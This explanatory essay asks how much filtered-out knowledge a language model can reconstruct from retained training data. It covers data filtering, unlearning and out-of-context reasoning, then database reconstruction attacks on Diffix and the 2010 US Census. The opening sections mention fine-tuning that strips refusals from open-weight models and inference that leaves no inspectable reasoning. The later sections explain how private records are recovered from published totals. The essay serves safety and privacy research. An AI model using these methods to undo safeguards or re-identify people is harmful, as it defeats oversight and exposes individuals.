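# Quantifying how much withheld knowledge a model can reconstruct from retained training data

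## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, many of them from the internet. Some of those documents cover subjects that could help a person do serious harm, such as biology, chemistry or cyber security, and many developers now remove them before training. A model may still be able to work out some of the removed information, because the remaining documents can overlap with the removed ones or imply what they said. Researchers want to measure how much of the removed knowledge a model can recover in this way.

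Suppose a developer censors a dangerous fact from the training data, but hints of it remain scattered across other documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues asked whether a model could infer the fact by piecing those hints together, without writing out its reasoning or looking anything up. Researchers call this ability out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from evidence seen only in training, with none of it in the prompt (the text that a user gives the model). It matters for oversight because a model that reaches a conclusion this way leaves no written steps to inspect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 managed it on small artificial puzzles, though not reliably, and Treutlein and colleagues thought models of that time were unlikely to do it where safety was at stake. Much stronger models have since replaced those two, so that judgement is weak evidence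 about current models.

### Training, and where developers intervene

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean the training text. During pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Whenever it predicts wrongly, the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Nearly all of a model's general knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on additional data, then adapts the model to a task or teaches it to refuse certain requests.

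Some developers keep a model's weights private and let users reach it only through a website or a programming interface. Others release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall published weights, and that anyone who has a copy can fine-tune it further, including to remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

Redaction, also called filtering, means removing documents, passages or words from the corpus before pretraining. The withheld knowledge is the facts and methods a developer deliberately keeps out this way, and the retained corpus is the text that remains. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier laboratories use at least basic filtering as part of their safety work.

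They do so mainly because the later remedies are weak. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to make open-weight models resist tampering and concludes that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a related reason for filtering at the source: once a model has learned harmful information, it is hard to remove fully with existing methods without damaging other abilities. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) starts from the position that filtering holds up better under fine-tuning than later removal does. The size of this advantage is disputed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the measured advantage depends on how the weights happen to represent the model, which an attacker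 can change with little effort.

A developer who discovers a problem only after pretraining could redact the corpus and start again, but building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Machine unlearning aims for the same result by altering the finished model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for a strict sense. Given a training set D and a precisely specified forget set F within it, unlearning succeeds if the altered model is indistinguishable, exactly or within a stated tolerance, from a model trained from scratch on D without F. Much of the literature uses the word more loosely, for any method that stops a model from giving certain answers. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish removal, which concerns the influence of training data on the weights, from suppression, which concerns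 the model's outputs; achieving one does not achieve the other.

The strict definition uses a model retrained on the redacted corpus as the standard for unlearning. If that model can work out a withheld fact from the remaining data, an unlearned model can do so too and still count as perfectly unlearned. Bogen and colleagues put quotation marks around "gold standard", the field's usual name for retraining without the data, partly because retraining offers no assurance about what the new model can generate.

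### A recipe with one ingredient missing

A harmless example is enough to show the mechanism. A cook sells a sauce whose label names nine ingredients and "one secret spice". A developer deletes from the training text every passage that identifies the spice. The target fact, meaning the single withheld fact whose recovery is being tested, is that the spice is fenugreek. A model could recover this fact in at least three ways.

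A model might deduce it. Suppose the retained corpus contains an inventory of the ten jars on the cook's shelf, including fenugreek, and an interview in which the cook says the sauce uses exactly what is on the shelf. The label accounts for the other nine jars, so the remaining ingredient must be fenugreek. None of these documents states the target fact, so a redactor who checked them one at a time would find nothing to delete. They contain supporting facts, which together imply the target fact or, in weaker cases, make it more probable. The deduction here is only as reliable as its premises, and it fails if the cook was joking in the interview.

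If the inventory is removed too, the model still has hundreds of customer reviews of the sauce. One mentions a smell like maple syrup, another a slight bitterness, and many say it reminds them of curry. Any single review fits many spices, but together they fit fenugreek much better than most other spices. A model that has learned from all of them may infer the answer with some confidence, though no number of reviews can rule out an unusual blend that tastes the same. This inference is also harder to prevent than the deduction, because deleting the inventory blocks the deduction at once, while deleting even fifty reviews changes very little.

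The remaining route, rediscovery, needs no documents about the sauce. A competent cook who has never read about it can buy a bottle and try one spice after another until the taste matches. The evidence comes from these trials. The cook's reading contributes general skill, which a developer could remove only by making the model ignorant of cooking. Rediscovery does need something to check each guess against, in this case the bottle. Without such a check, the experimenter cannot tell a success from a failure.

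Reconstruction is the recovery of a target fact that the retained corpus never states, whether by deduction, inference or rediscovery. A correct answer alone does not show reconstruction, because it could be a guess. Someone who had seen only the list of ten jars would guess fenugreek correctly one time in ten. That rate is the baseline, which is how often a guesser would be right without the retained evidence under study. Only success above the baseline can show what that evidence revealed.

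### Recall and reading

A model can also give the correct answer for two other reasons. The first is that the filter failed. Suppose the filter searched for the word "fenugreek", but a food blog calls the spice by its Hindi name, methi. The blog is a missed copy, a direct statement of the target fact that survived the redaction. A model that learned from it has recalled the answer rather than reconstructed it.

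It is hard to be sure that filtering has removed every copy of the withheld material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls accurate labelling of documents at scale a critical challenge. One filter it reviews found 98% of its target material, which would still leave one such document in fifty. O'Brien and colleagues set their own filters to remove too much so that fewer documents would slip through. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that unwanted words also appear inside otherwise harmless text. Bogen and colleagues give an example from image generation. The model CommonCanvas was trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet it produces an image when a user asks for the character. Its training set did include personal photographs in which Mickey Mouse appeared, so the result is poor evidence that the model pieced the character together from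 unrelated material.

Researchers were surprised that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. Unless somebody has searched the corpus thoroughly, a missed copy explains a surprising answer at least as well as reconstruction does. The distinction also matters in practice because a better filter reduces what a model can recall but not what it can reconstruct.

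The second event is reading. A user pastes the full recipe into the prompt, or a search tool fetches it, and the model repeats the secret ingredient. O'Brien and colleagues found that models with filtered training data could still use dangerous information when they received it this way. This seriously limits filtering as a safeguard, but it shows only that the models understood the text they were given.

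Some prompts don't fit cleanly into either category. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who removes a person's records before retraining a model. A user then supplies the person's address and demographic details, which the model combines with patterns it learned from data about similar people to reveal the person's state of health. The model did more than read the prompt, which did not contain the health record. But the user did contribute auxiliary information, which is anything that the person or model attempting a reconstruction knows from outside the protected data. How much can be reconstructed from a redacted corpus therefore depends partly on what auxiliary information the user has.

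### Facts that follow and facts that someone must observe

Some facts, such as telephone numbers, could easily have been otherwise, and only observation can supply them. If the area code of an American number is public, the remaining seven digits allow at most ten million possibilities. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model may generate a particular number even after a developer has removed all the data associated with it, because the model knows what telephone numbers look like. But knowing the format does not help it pick the right one. When the retained corpus holds no trace of a contingent fact, and the model has no other access to the world, greater intelligence will not raise the success rate above the baseline.

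A theorem is at the other extreme. If a developer deleted every statement and proof of Pythagoras's theorem from the corpus, the theorem would still follow from Euclid's axioms. The deductive closure of a set of facts is everything that can be derived from them by given rules, so the theorem stays in the closure as long as the axioms stay in the corpus. A fact in the closure may still be hard to derive. A derivation can run to hundreds of pages, and mathematicians have taken centuries to discover some consequences of familiar axioms. A particular model may therefore reach only a small part of the closure.

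The recipe shows that the two categories overlap. The choice of fenugreek is contingent, because no principle of chemistry or cookery requires it. It also follows logically from the inventory, the interview and the label once all three are in the corpus, because they record observations that somebody made. Whether a fact is entailed therefore depends on what else the developer has kept. Practical methods in most fields are probably a mixture of steps that a capable reader could derive from general principles and settings that somebody once had to measure.

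This makes it difficult even to say what to remove. Yoon and colleagues ask what forgetting "Paris is the capital of France" would require, and whether it extends to the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If that statement stays, and another document places the tower in Paris, a model can infer the deleted fact. But a developer can also remove too much. Bogen and colleagues give the extreme example of the character of Spiderman. To withhold it, a developer could delete everything about comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue, but would lose a great deal that nobody meant to withhold.

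### What would count as a formal guarantee

A developer can test a redacted model by asking it about the secret spice in a hundred different ways. If all hundred attempts fail, that is evidence of safety, but the next attempt may succeed. A formal guarantee is a proved bound, under stated assumptions, on how much any adversary in a defined class can learn. An adversary here is any person or program trying to recover what the developer withheld. The class specifies what adversaries may do, such as only ask questions, or download the weights and fine-tune them.

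Rosati and colleagues give a precise version for fine-tuning attacks, which they call a certificate. Take a family of attacks, and for each attack A let τ(A) be the number of training updates it needs to restore a removed ability. A certificate is a number B for which

B ≤ τ(A) for every attack A in the family.

The bound must hold for the fastest possible attack, including one nobody has tried, so experiments alone cannot establish it. If the fastest of five tested attacks took 1,000 updates, the true minimum is at most 1,000, but it could be three. Because testing more attacks can only lower the estimate of a model's resistance, establishing a lower bound requires a proof.

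It is equally important to ask what quantity the guarantee bounds. One common form of the strict definition of unlearning, which Yoon and colleagues set out, compares probabilities. For every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two models exchanged. Small values of ε and δ force the two to behave almost identically. Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, and suppose the retrained model, using only the retained corpus, names fenugreek 90% of the time. It fails 10% of the time, so the unlearned model may fail at most about 11% of the time. The guarantee then requires the unlearned model to give the secret away in at least 88.9% of cases. The mathematics is sound and the protection is strong, but what it protects is the influence of the deleted documents.

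A similar gap appears in the setting that Rosati and colleagues analyse, where the safe and harmful documents are independent random samples. Complete filtering leaves the weights statistically independent of the particular harmful sample that the developer removed, but not of all knowledge about the subject, because the safe documents can support the same task. For the recipe, a useful guarantee would instead have to bound the probability that an adversary of a stated kind, with the model and any auxiliary information the assumptions allow, names the right spice more often than the baseline.

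## How private records are recovered from published totals

The most developed theory of reconstruction concerns statistical databases rather than text. A hospital, for example, might keep its patients' records secret but answer questions about totals, such as how many patients over sixty have diabetes. An adversary tries to infer individual patients' records from the totals. Computer scientists have proved how accurate such answers can be before nearly every record becomes recoverable.

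Two exact answers can be enough to reveal one person's private information. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a Mr. X, whom the adversary knows to be in a medical database. The adversary asks how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. The difference between the answers shows whether Mr. X has the trait. A rule against questions about small groups wouldn't prevent this, because both questions cover almost everybody. Refusing suspicious combinations of questions doesn't solve the problem either. A refusal can itself reveal information, and if the query language is rich enough, no procedure can always tell whether two questions form such a pair.

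A common remedy is for the curator, who holds the data and answers the questions, to add a small random error, called noise, to each answer. If each of the two totals may be off by five, their difference reveals little about one person. But Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* that this protection can fail when an adversary combines many answers.

### Asking about every subset

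In their model, each of n people has one secret bit, which is 1 if the person has some trait and 0 if not. A query requests the number of 1s among a subset of the people. The adversary knows who is in each subset. The curator may give any answer within E of the true total, choosing the errors either at random or to mislead.

Suppose the adversary asks for the total of every possible subset, of which there are 2ⁿ. The adversary then looks for a candidate database, a list of n guessed bits whose subset totals each lie within E of the corresponding answer. At least one candidate exists, because the true database meets this condition. The adversary may find a different one, but by Dinur and Nissim's first theorem, it differs from the true database in at most 4E places.

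The proof is short. Let A be the set of people whose true bit is 1 but whose candidate bit is 0, and write |A| for the number of people in it. One of the queries asked about exactly this set. The true total for A is |A|, while the candidate's total is 0. The curator's answer a lies within E of both, so

|A| ≤ | |A| − a | + | a − 0 | ≤ E + E = 2E.

Let B be the set of people whose true bit is 0 but whose candidate bit is 1. For B the true total is 0 and the candidate's total is |B|, so |B| ≤ 2E by the same reasoning. The candidate's bits are wrong only for people in A and B, so at most 4E of them are wrong. The adversary doesn't need to know who is in A or B, because they have asked about every subset, including these two.

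With n = 100 and E = 5, the candidate gets at most 20 bits wrong, while tossing a coin for each person would get about 50 wrong. An adversary who already knows that only ten of the hundred people have the trait can do better than coin tossing by writing 0 for everybody, which makes ten mistakes and needs no queries. A guarantee of at most 20 mistakes doesn't improve on that guess, but at E = 1 the guarantee is at most four mistakes, which is better.

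Enough noise protects people but makes the answers less useful. For example, the curator could answer every query with half the number of people in the subset. No answer would be off by more than 50, and the answers would reveal nothing about anybody, but they would be useless.

The method is impractical because a hundred people have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, and an adversary making a billion queries a second would need some 40 trillion years. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains why large numbers of queries are sometimes unavoidable. A curator could discard a random half of the records, answer from the other half and double each count. In a large database of n records, these answers can stay within 5% of n even when the number of queries grows exponentially with n. An adversary cannot recover the discarded bits from these answers. If the bits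 are like coin tosses, an adversary who learns all of the remaining half and guesses the rest will be right about 75% of the time. An attack that guarantees 80% accuracy at this level of noise therefore needs exponentially many queries.

### A few thousand random questions

Dinur and Nissim's second theorem assumes more accurate answers, which makes the attack practical. The adversary needs only about n log² n queries, as stated by Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007) in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*. For a hundred people, this is roughly 4,400 queries, using base-2 logarithms. Later versions of the attack need only a fixed multiple of n queries.

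The adversary chooses each subset by tossing a coin for every person, so that a typical query covers about half the database. Each answer a_q to a query q then gives a constraint on the unknown bits x₁ to xₙ:

a_q − E ≤ (sum of xᵢ over the people i in q) ≤ a_q + E.

Searching through every list of zeros and ones would take too long, so the adversary lets each xᵢ be any number between 0 and 1. This turns the task into a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints, which computers can solve quickly. If the solution gives one patient 0.93 and another 0.2, the adversary rounds these to 1 and 0.

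To see why the rounded list comes close to the truth, suppose a candidate list of zeros and ones is wrong about d people. A random query includes each of those people with probability one half, and each one included moves the candidate's total one above or below the true total. If the mistakes go in both directions, most of these differences cancel, leaving a typical gap of about half the square root of d. The gap is larger if the mistakes mostly go the same way.

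The candidate fits a query's answer only if this gap is at most 2E, since both totals must lie within E of the answer. When √d is much larger than E, each random query has a good chance of ruling the candidate out. A candidate can differ from the truth in at most 3ⁿ ways, because each position is too high, too low or right. The chance that a bad candidate fits every answer falls exponentially with the number of queries, so a large enough multiple of n queries will almost certainly rule out all the bad candidates. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, gives this argument for lists of zeros and ones, and notes that a bound of the same order holds for the fractional lists that a linear program produces. The number of wrong bits after rounding is then at most a constant times E².

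### Why the square root of n matters

A bound of E² is informative only if E² is well below n, which means the error must be well below √n. In a database of a million people, √n is 1,000. If every answer is accurate to within 50, E² is 2,500. Even if the constant in the theorem were 10, the adversary would get at most 25,000 bits wrong, or 2.5% of the database. If the error can reach 1,000, E² equals the number of bits in the database, and the bound is no longer informative.

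The same square root appears in ordinary sampling error. Suppose the hospital's patients are a random sample from a large population in which half the people have the trait. The number of patients with the trait then varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of √n/2. For 10,000 patients that is 50 people, or half a percentage point. A researcher studying the wider population already has to accept this uncertainty, so noise of a similar size does fairly little harm. The attack works on answers considerably more precise than that. The trade-off is harsher for anyone, such as a census office, who needs exact counts of the people in the database itself, because those counts have no sampling error to begin with.

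Dwork and Roth summarize these results as the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy". They stress that it applies to every technique for protecting a database, including differential privacy, which researchers developed partly in response to these attacks. The law still allows curators to protect privacy by answering few questions. Dwork and Nissim, in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, point out that as databases grow, curators can realistically limit queries to far fewer than the number of people in the data. Less noise may then be enough, because the result for n log² n queries no longer applies.

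However, keeping errors above the √n threshold does not make a system private. A curator who answers from a random half of the records introduces errors of roughly √n, which prevents reconstruction of the full database but may expose everyone in the chosen half. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues add that an adversary can sometimes tell whether a particular person is in a dataset even when the errors are much larger than √n. Dinur and Nissim's theorems identify a level of accuracy at which privacy certainly fails, so avoiding that level meets only a very low standard.

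### When some of the answers are false

Dinur and Nissim's linear program needs every answer to be within E of the truth, so a single wildly false total can leave it with no solution. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar showed that occasionally giving false answers is still a weak defence. Their adversary chooses the candidate whose totals have the smallest sum of absolute differences from the curator's answers, even if it doesn't fit every answer. A few extreme values have little effect on this choice, much as they have little effect on a median.

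For queries that weight each person by a random number from a normal distribution, the method tolerates any fraction of arbitrarily false answers below about 23.9%, as long as the rest have only small errors. This threshold comes from the curator's best strategy for making the adversary accept a particular wrong database. Switching from the true database to the wrong one would shift each answer by a normally distributed amount. The curator does best to falsify the answers with the largest shifts, and succeeds once these make up more than half of the total shift. In a normal distribution, the largest 23.9% of the shifts make up half of the total, so a curator who falsifies more answers than that can make the linear program return any database.

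To do this, the curator must choose which answers to falsify based on the queries. If the curator chooses without looking at the queries, the adversary can tolerate any fraction of false answers below one half. If the errors are random and as likely to be too high as too low, the method tolerates large errors in any fraction of the answers short of all of them. Ordinary noise is symmetric in this way, so Dwork and colleagues conclude that a curator who relies on it must add noise on the scale of √n to almost every answer.

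An adversary with unlimited computing power can succeed when only slightly more than half the answers are accurate. With fewer accurate answers, other databases may fit as well as the true one, but the adversary can still narrow down the candidates. If a third of the answers are accurate, for instance, one attack produces at most three candidate databases, one of which is close to the true one.

Many statisticians would rather have a "noisy table", a distorted copy of the data that they can analyse as they like, than a curator who answers questions one at a time. Dwork and colleagues observe that an adversary can run the same queries on the table, so the same attack works if too many of the results are accurate. In *The Price of Privately Releasing Contingency Tables*, Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and colleagues extend the lower bounds on noise from random subsets to the cross-tabulations that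 government agencies publish, such as the number of people with blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August.

### An attack on a commercial system

Companies could long dismiss such attacks as theoretical. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gave them some room to do so because it considers only the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify people. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, set out to show that the attack works on a real product. They chose Diffix, which let analysts run unlimited counting queries on a sensitive database. Its maker, Aircloak, advertised it as GDPR-compliant and offered prizes of up to $5,000 to anyone who could break it.

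Diffix added normally distributed noise to each count. Every extra condition in a query added another layer of noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise depended on the wording of the query and on the records it selected, so an analyst could not remove the noise just by repeating a question and averaging the answers. Diffix also suppressed small counts and banned many operations, including OR.

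The target was a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank, each with a client number and a status from A to D. Cohen and Nissim assumed that the adversary knew the client numbers and wanted to learn which loans had status C. Their main obstacle was describing random subsets of clients, because listing a subset client by client would take many conditions, and the resulting noise would overwhelm the answer. They instead used the client numbers to build subsets that looked random but had short descriptions. A query multiplied each number by a prime, raised the result to a power such as 0.7, and included the client if a chosen digit of the result was divisible by 2 (or, in other queries, by 5). Combining 25 primes, 14 powers, five digit positions and two divisors gave 3,500 queries.

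They first attacked the 73 loans with client numbers between 2000 and 3000. Despite noise with a standard deviation of 4, the linear program recovered the status of all 73 correctly. It also recovered every status in three other ranges, with 110, 130 and 142 loans. The noise in these tests was between a third and a half of √n, so the attack worked without almost exact answers.

These perfect scores come from a later reanalysis. During the challenge itself, a slightly different linear program scored 100%, 100%, 95.4% and 75.4% on the four ranges, and on the last range extra queries made the result worse. Cohen and Nissim traced the problem to rounding, because large client numbers raised to high powers needed more digits of precision than Diffix seemed to support. When they dropped the queries with the highest powers, accuracy on the last range rose to 100%. They noticed the problem because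 Aircloak had given them the true data to check against, and a real adversary would have had more difficulty noticing it. The 75.4% is also hard to interpret without knowing how common the target status was in that range, since a lopsided split would make a high score easy to get by guessing.

Cohen and Nissim then simulated the system to see how accuracy depends on noise and on the number of queries. For a database of 100 records, where √n is 10, they found:

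| Noise (standard deviation) | Queries | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,150 | passes 95% |
| 4 | 2,050 | passes 99% |
| 5 | 2,550 | falls below 99% |
| 7 | 2,550 | falls below 95% |

At this size, accuracy declines gradually as the noise approaches √n. Extra queries help the attacker because independent errors tend to cancel, so a curator who allows more queries must add more noise to each answer. Computing power was not an obstacle, since a laptop solved every linear program in under four seconds.

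The method of Dwork, McSherry and Talwar also did better in the simulations than Dinur and Nissim's original method. Normal noise has no maximum, so an adversary who uses Dinur and Nissim's program has to choose the limit E. When E was small, the program often had no solution, and raising it let in worse candidates.

Aircloak changed Diffix in response. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* describes a second attack, which Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman carried out in 2020, and reports that the vulnerabilities found in both rounds have since been addressed. According to *Diffix Elm* (2022), a later version no longer lets an analyst specify which individuals an answer may include. A linear-program attack on that version works only if the data has text columns that identify each person and consist largely of random characters, and the adversary already knows every value in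 those columns. This defence restricts the questions instead of adding noise on the scale of √n, so it works only if the restrictions hold. Cohen and Nissim had already found one unexpected way to describe an irregular subset.

### What the theorems assume

All these attacks require the adversary to know which people each answer counts. In the original model, the adversary names them directly. In a real system, the adversary has to pick them out by attributes such as age or client number, and cannot separate two people whose known attributes are identical. This knowledge is auxiliary information, and collecting it may be the hardest part of an attack. The adversary can sometimes get it from the system itself. In one simulation, Cohen and Nissim tried to find out which client numbers between 2500 and 2600 were in use, and identified 11 of the 12 with no false positives.

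The adversary also needs a limit on the errors, either in every answer, as in Dinur and Nissim's theorems, or in most answers. The restriction to one secret bit per person is only a convenience, since the same methods work for secret numbers. In *Confidence-ranked reconstruction of census microdata from published statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues have since used other techniques to recover entire rows of data from totals.

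Finally, each secret bit has to enter many answers, in combinations that overlap irregularly. A histogram fails this condition because it counts each person only once. Running totals also fail it, though they count most people many times. Suppose the hospital orders its patients by age and publishes, for each patient, how many people up to and including that patient have the trait. If the true bits are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the candidate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on is wrong about every patient, yet none of its running totals is off by more than 1, so a tiny amount of noise hides the difference. A curator can give strong privacy protection for histograms and running totals with errors far below √n.

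The theorems do not assume any pattern among the secret bits. They hold even if each bit was set by a coin toss, because all the information comes from answers that the curator computed from those bits. If the hospital deletes a patient's record before it computes any totals, that patient's bit affects no answer and cannot be recovered from the totals. Redacting a training corpus is closer to this kind of deletion than to adding noise. Even if traces of a withheld fact survive in the retained corpus, there is no list of which documents depend on that fact and no limit on the error in each document. Dinur and Nissim's adversary has the equivalent of both, so the figures of 4E and √n have no direct counterpart for text.

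## The reconstruction of the 2010 United States census

The attack on Diffix recovered a few hundred loan records. The United States Census Bureau tried reconstruction on a far larger scale, using the tables from its own 2010 census of 308.7 million people. American law lets the Bureau publish statistics but forbids any publication that identifies a person's answers. The experiment tested an assumption the Bureau had long shared with other statistical agencies, that tables of totals reveal less than individual records and so need weaker protection.

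### A block with three residents

A single statistic can reveal too much about a very small group. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2019), in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, give the example of a block with two residents whose average age is 35. Either resident can work out the other's age from their own, so a 40-year-old learns that the neighbour is 30. An outsider can often infer individuals' details by combining several tables.

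Suppose a block has three residents, and a table gives their median age as 30 and their mean age as 40. The three ages add up to 120 and the middle one is 30, so the youngest and oldest add up to 90. The youngest resident could be any age from 0 to 30, which leaves 31 possible sets of ages. Another table lists two female residents with a mean age of 19, so their ages add up to 38. Only the youngest and middle residents can have ages with that total. The youngest is therefore a girl of 8, and the oldest is a man of 82. The agency may have left out the average age of male residents because it would describe one person, but it can be calculated from the other figures.

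Race works in the same way. Suppose the tables count two White residents and one Asian resident, and show that one of the two adults is Asian. The girl must then be White, but two lists of residents still fit:

| | Girl, 8 | Woman, 30 | Man, 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list | White | White | Asian |
| Second list | White | Asian | White |

An adversary now knows the girl's whole record but has to guess between two possibilities for the adults. With a table of race by sex, the adversary could tell which is correct. Real blocks have too many possibilities to work through by hand, so the adversary turns the published figures into constraints, as Dinur and Nissim's adversary does, and uses a program called a solver to search for lists of records that satisfy them.

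### Thirty-four tables

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) reports the full experiment. The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics. The researchers used 34 sets of tables, which contain about 5 billion independent figures for inhabited areas, or roughly 16 for every resident. They tried to recover each person's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not). A census block is the smallest area for which the Census Bureau publishes data. About 6.2 million blocks had residents in 2010, and some had only one.

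The block tables give exact ages up to 21, then mostly bands of two to five years. Two of these tables together determine the number of males and females in every age band on every block. The solver only had to work out race, ethnicity and exact ages within the bands, and tables for larger areas helped with the ages.

The researchers compared the reconstructed records with the Bureau's confidential file of census responses and found that 46.6% matched a real record on all five variables. When age only had to fall in the right band, 91.9% matched, so most of the mismatches were small errors in age.

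An outside attacker can't check a reconstruction against the confidential file, but for many blocks doesn't need to. With ages grouped into bands, only one list of residents fits the tables in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, and anyone can establish this from public data. Small blocks were the most exposed. Only one list fits in 99.5% of blocks with fewer than ten residents, compared with about 1% of those with a thousand or more. Abowd and colleagues also calculated that, across the country, at most 20.1% of the records in any list that fits the tables could differ from the file behind them.

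Extra tables can only narrow the possibilities. With 32 tables, 65% of blocks had a single solution. Adding two tables about race raised this share to 70%, which covered 14.3 million more people.

### Putting names to the records

The reconstructed records have no names, so an attacker also needs auxiliary information, which in this experiment was a list of named people with their block, sex and age. The attacker matches each person to a reconstructed record with the same three details, then takes the person's race and ethnicity from that record. Abowd and colleagues call each match a putative re-identification, and count it as confirmed if the person gave those answers in the census.

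They tried two lists. One came from commercial data from about 2010, which often did not match the census. The other was an extract from the census itself, which represented what an attacker with excellent information would have.

| Attacker's list | People on the list | Putative | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data | 286.7 million | 166.1 million | 68.5 million | 41.2% |
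| Census extract | 276.0 million | 267.8 million | 208.5 million | 77.9% |

Precision is the share of putative re-identifications that were correct.

The Bureau had earlier announced a lower figure for the well-informed attacker. *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census' motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) reports it as roughly 180 million confirmed re-identifications, or 58% of the population. The newer figure of 208.5 million is 75.5% of the people on the list, but about 67.5% of the whole population. Almost half of the apparent rise from 58% to 75.5% therefore comes from using a smaller denominator, and the rest comes from refinements to the researchers' models.

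### Why swapping gave little protection

The Bureau had altered the data before publishing the 2010 tables, mainly by swapping the recorded locations of pairs of households. Almost any household could be chosen, but the Bureau favoured those in small blocks and those with a member whose race was unique on the block. It paired each one with a household that had the same numbers of people and adults. A reader who found one Asian resident in the tables for a block therefore could not be sure that this person lived there.

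Swapping changed few records. According to Abowd and colleagues, the swapped and original files agreed on 96.4% of records when ages were grouped into bands, but on only 74.0% in blocks with fewer than ten residents. If an agency swaps 1% of households, an attacker who recovers a record can still be 99% confident that it is genuine.

The Bureau also helped the attacker by swapping households before it calculated the tables. Every table came from the same swapped file, so the tables were consistent with one another. Dinur and Nissim's theorems concern totals that contain errors, but these totals were exact for the swapped population. The solver could therefore recover that population, most of which was identical to the real one. The researchers did not try to reverse the swaps, which an attacker with good outside data might sometimes manage.

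### Would guessing do as well?

The best-known objection is that many of these matches would happen by chance. Ruggles and Van Riper, in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, compared the Bureau's work to a clinical trial without a control group. They generated random residents from national statistics and concluded that chance alone would produce most of the matches the Bureau had reported. Ruggles also argued that an investigator would give up after finding that most of the reconstructed data were wrong.

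In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis (2022) used an even simpler method, guessing that everyone belongs to the largest racial and ethnic group on their block. Francis called this a "simple inference non-attack" because the Bureau publishes block tables so that people can learn the make-up of a neighbourhood.

The Bureau's later figures support the critics on national totals. Abowd and colleagues tested the same majority guess. With the commercial list, it was correct for 76.3 million people, more than the reconstruction's 68.5 million. With the census extract, it was correct for 205.1 million, slightly fewer than the reconstruction's 208.5 million. The total number of re-identifications is therefore very weak evidence that anyone's confidentiality was at risk.

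The researchers replied that national totals hide the people who are most exposed. On a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing that everyone is White will always misidentify the Asian resident. Leaving the census would not protect the other nine, because an outsider would still guess their race correctly. To measure what a person's own answers reveal, one should compare the published tables with tables calculated without that person. Anything an attacker can infer from both is a general fact about the neighbourhood, while any extra accuracy from the published tables comes from the person's own record.

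Repeating the experiment without each of 308.7 million people in turn would be impractical. Abowd and colleagues instead looked at people for whom a difference should be easy to see. These people differed from their block's largest racial and ethnic group, were the only resident of their sex and age band, and lived on a block with a single solution. The census extract contained 3.36 million of them. The attack found a match for 2.42 million and gave the correct race and ethnicity for 95.2% of those. Most of the others had no match because swapping had left no record with the right sex and age band on their block.

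A guesser who picks each race and ethnicity in proportion to its share of the block was right for 20.2% of the same people. This is 75 percentage points below the reconstruction's rate, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The proportional guesser is a fairer comparison than the majority guess, which was right for only 2.5%, since the group consists of people who differ from their block's majority. One limitation is that the researchers used confidential responses to identify these people, while a real attacker would have to identify them from the reconstruction.

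Abowd and colleagues also dispute how Ruggles and Van Riper counted matches. They argue that letting one record match several people overstates the rate of matches expected by chance. In the Bureau's method, each record can match only one person.

Although the average reconstructed record is unreliable, an investigator who wants only a few thousand reliable records could look for those and ignore millions of doubtful ones. The investigator could begin with blocks that have only one solution. For other blocks, the method of Dick and colleagues ranks reconstructed records by how likely they are to be real. Desfontaines explains that the method runs a randomized reconstruction many times and treats the records that keep reappearing as more likely to be real.

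### One reconstruction or many

Muralidhar (2022) raised a different problem in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*. The Bureau had relied on just one reconstruction, but the tables allow a practically infinite number, which assign different identities to the same records. With the two adults in the toy block, for example, an attacker who found only the first list would have no reason to prefer it to the second.

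The analysis of alternative solutions largely answers this objection. Exact ages remain uncertain for many adults, but when ages are grouped into bands, the records of 97 million people are the same in every solution, and the limit of 20.1% applies to the country as a whole. Muralidhar's argument is strongest for large blocks, which rarely have only one solution.

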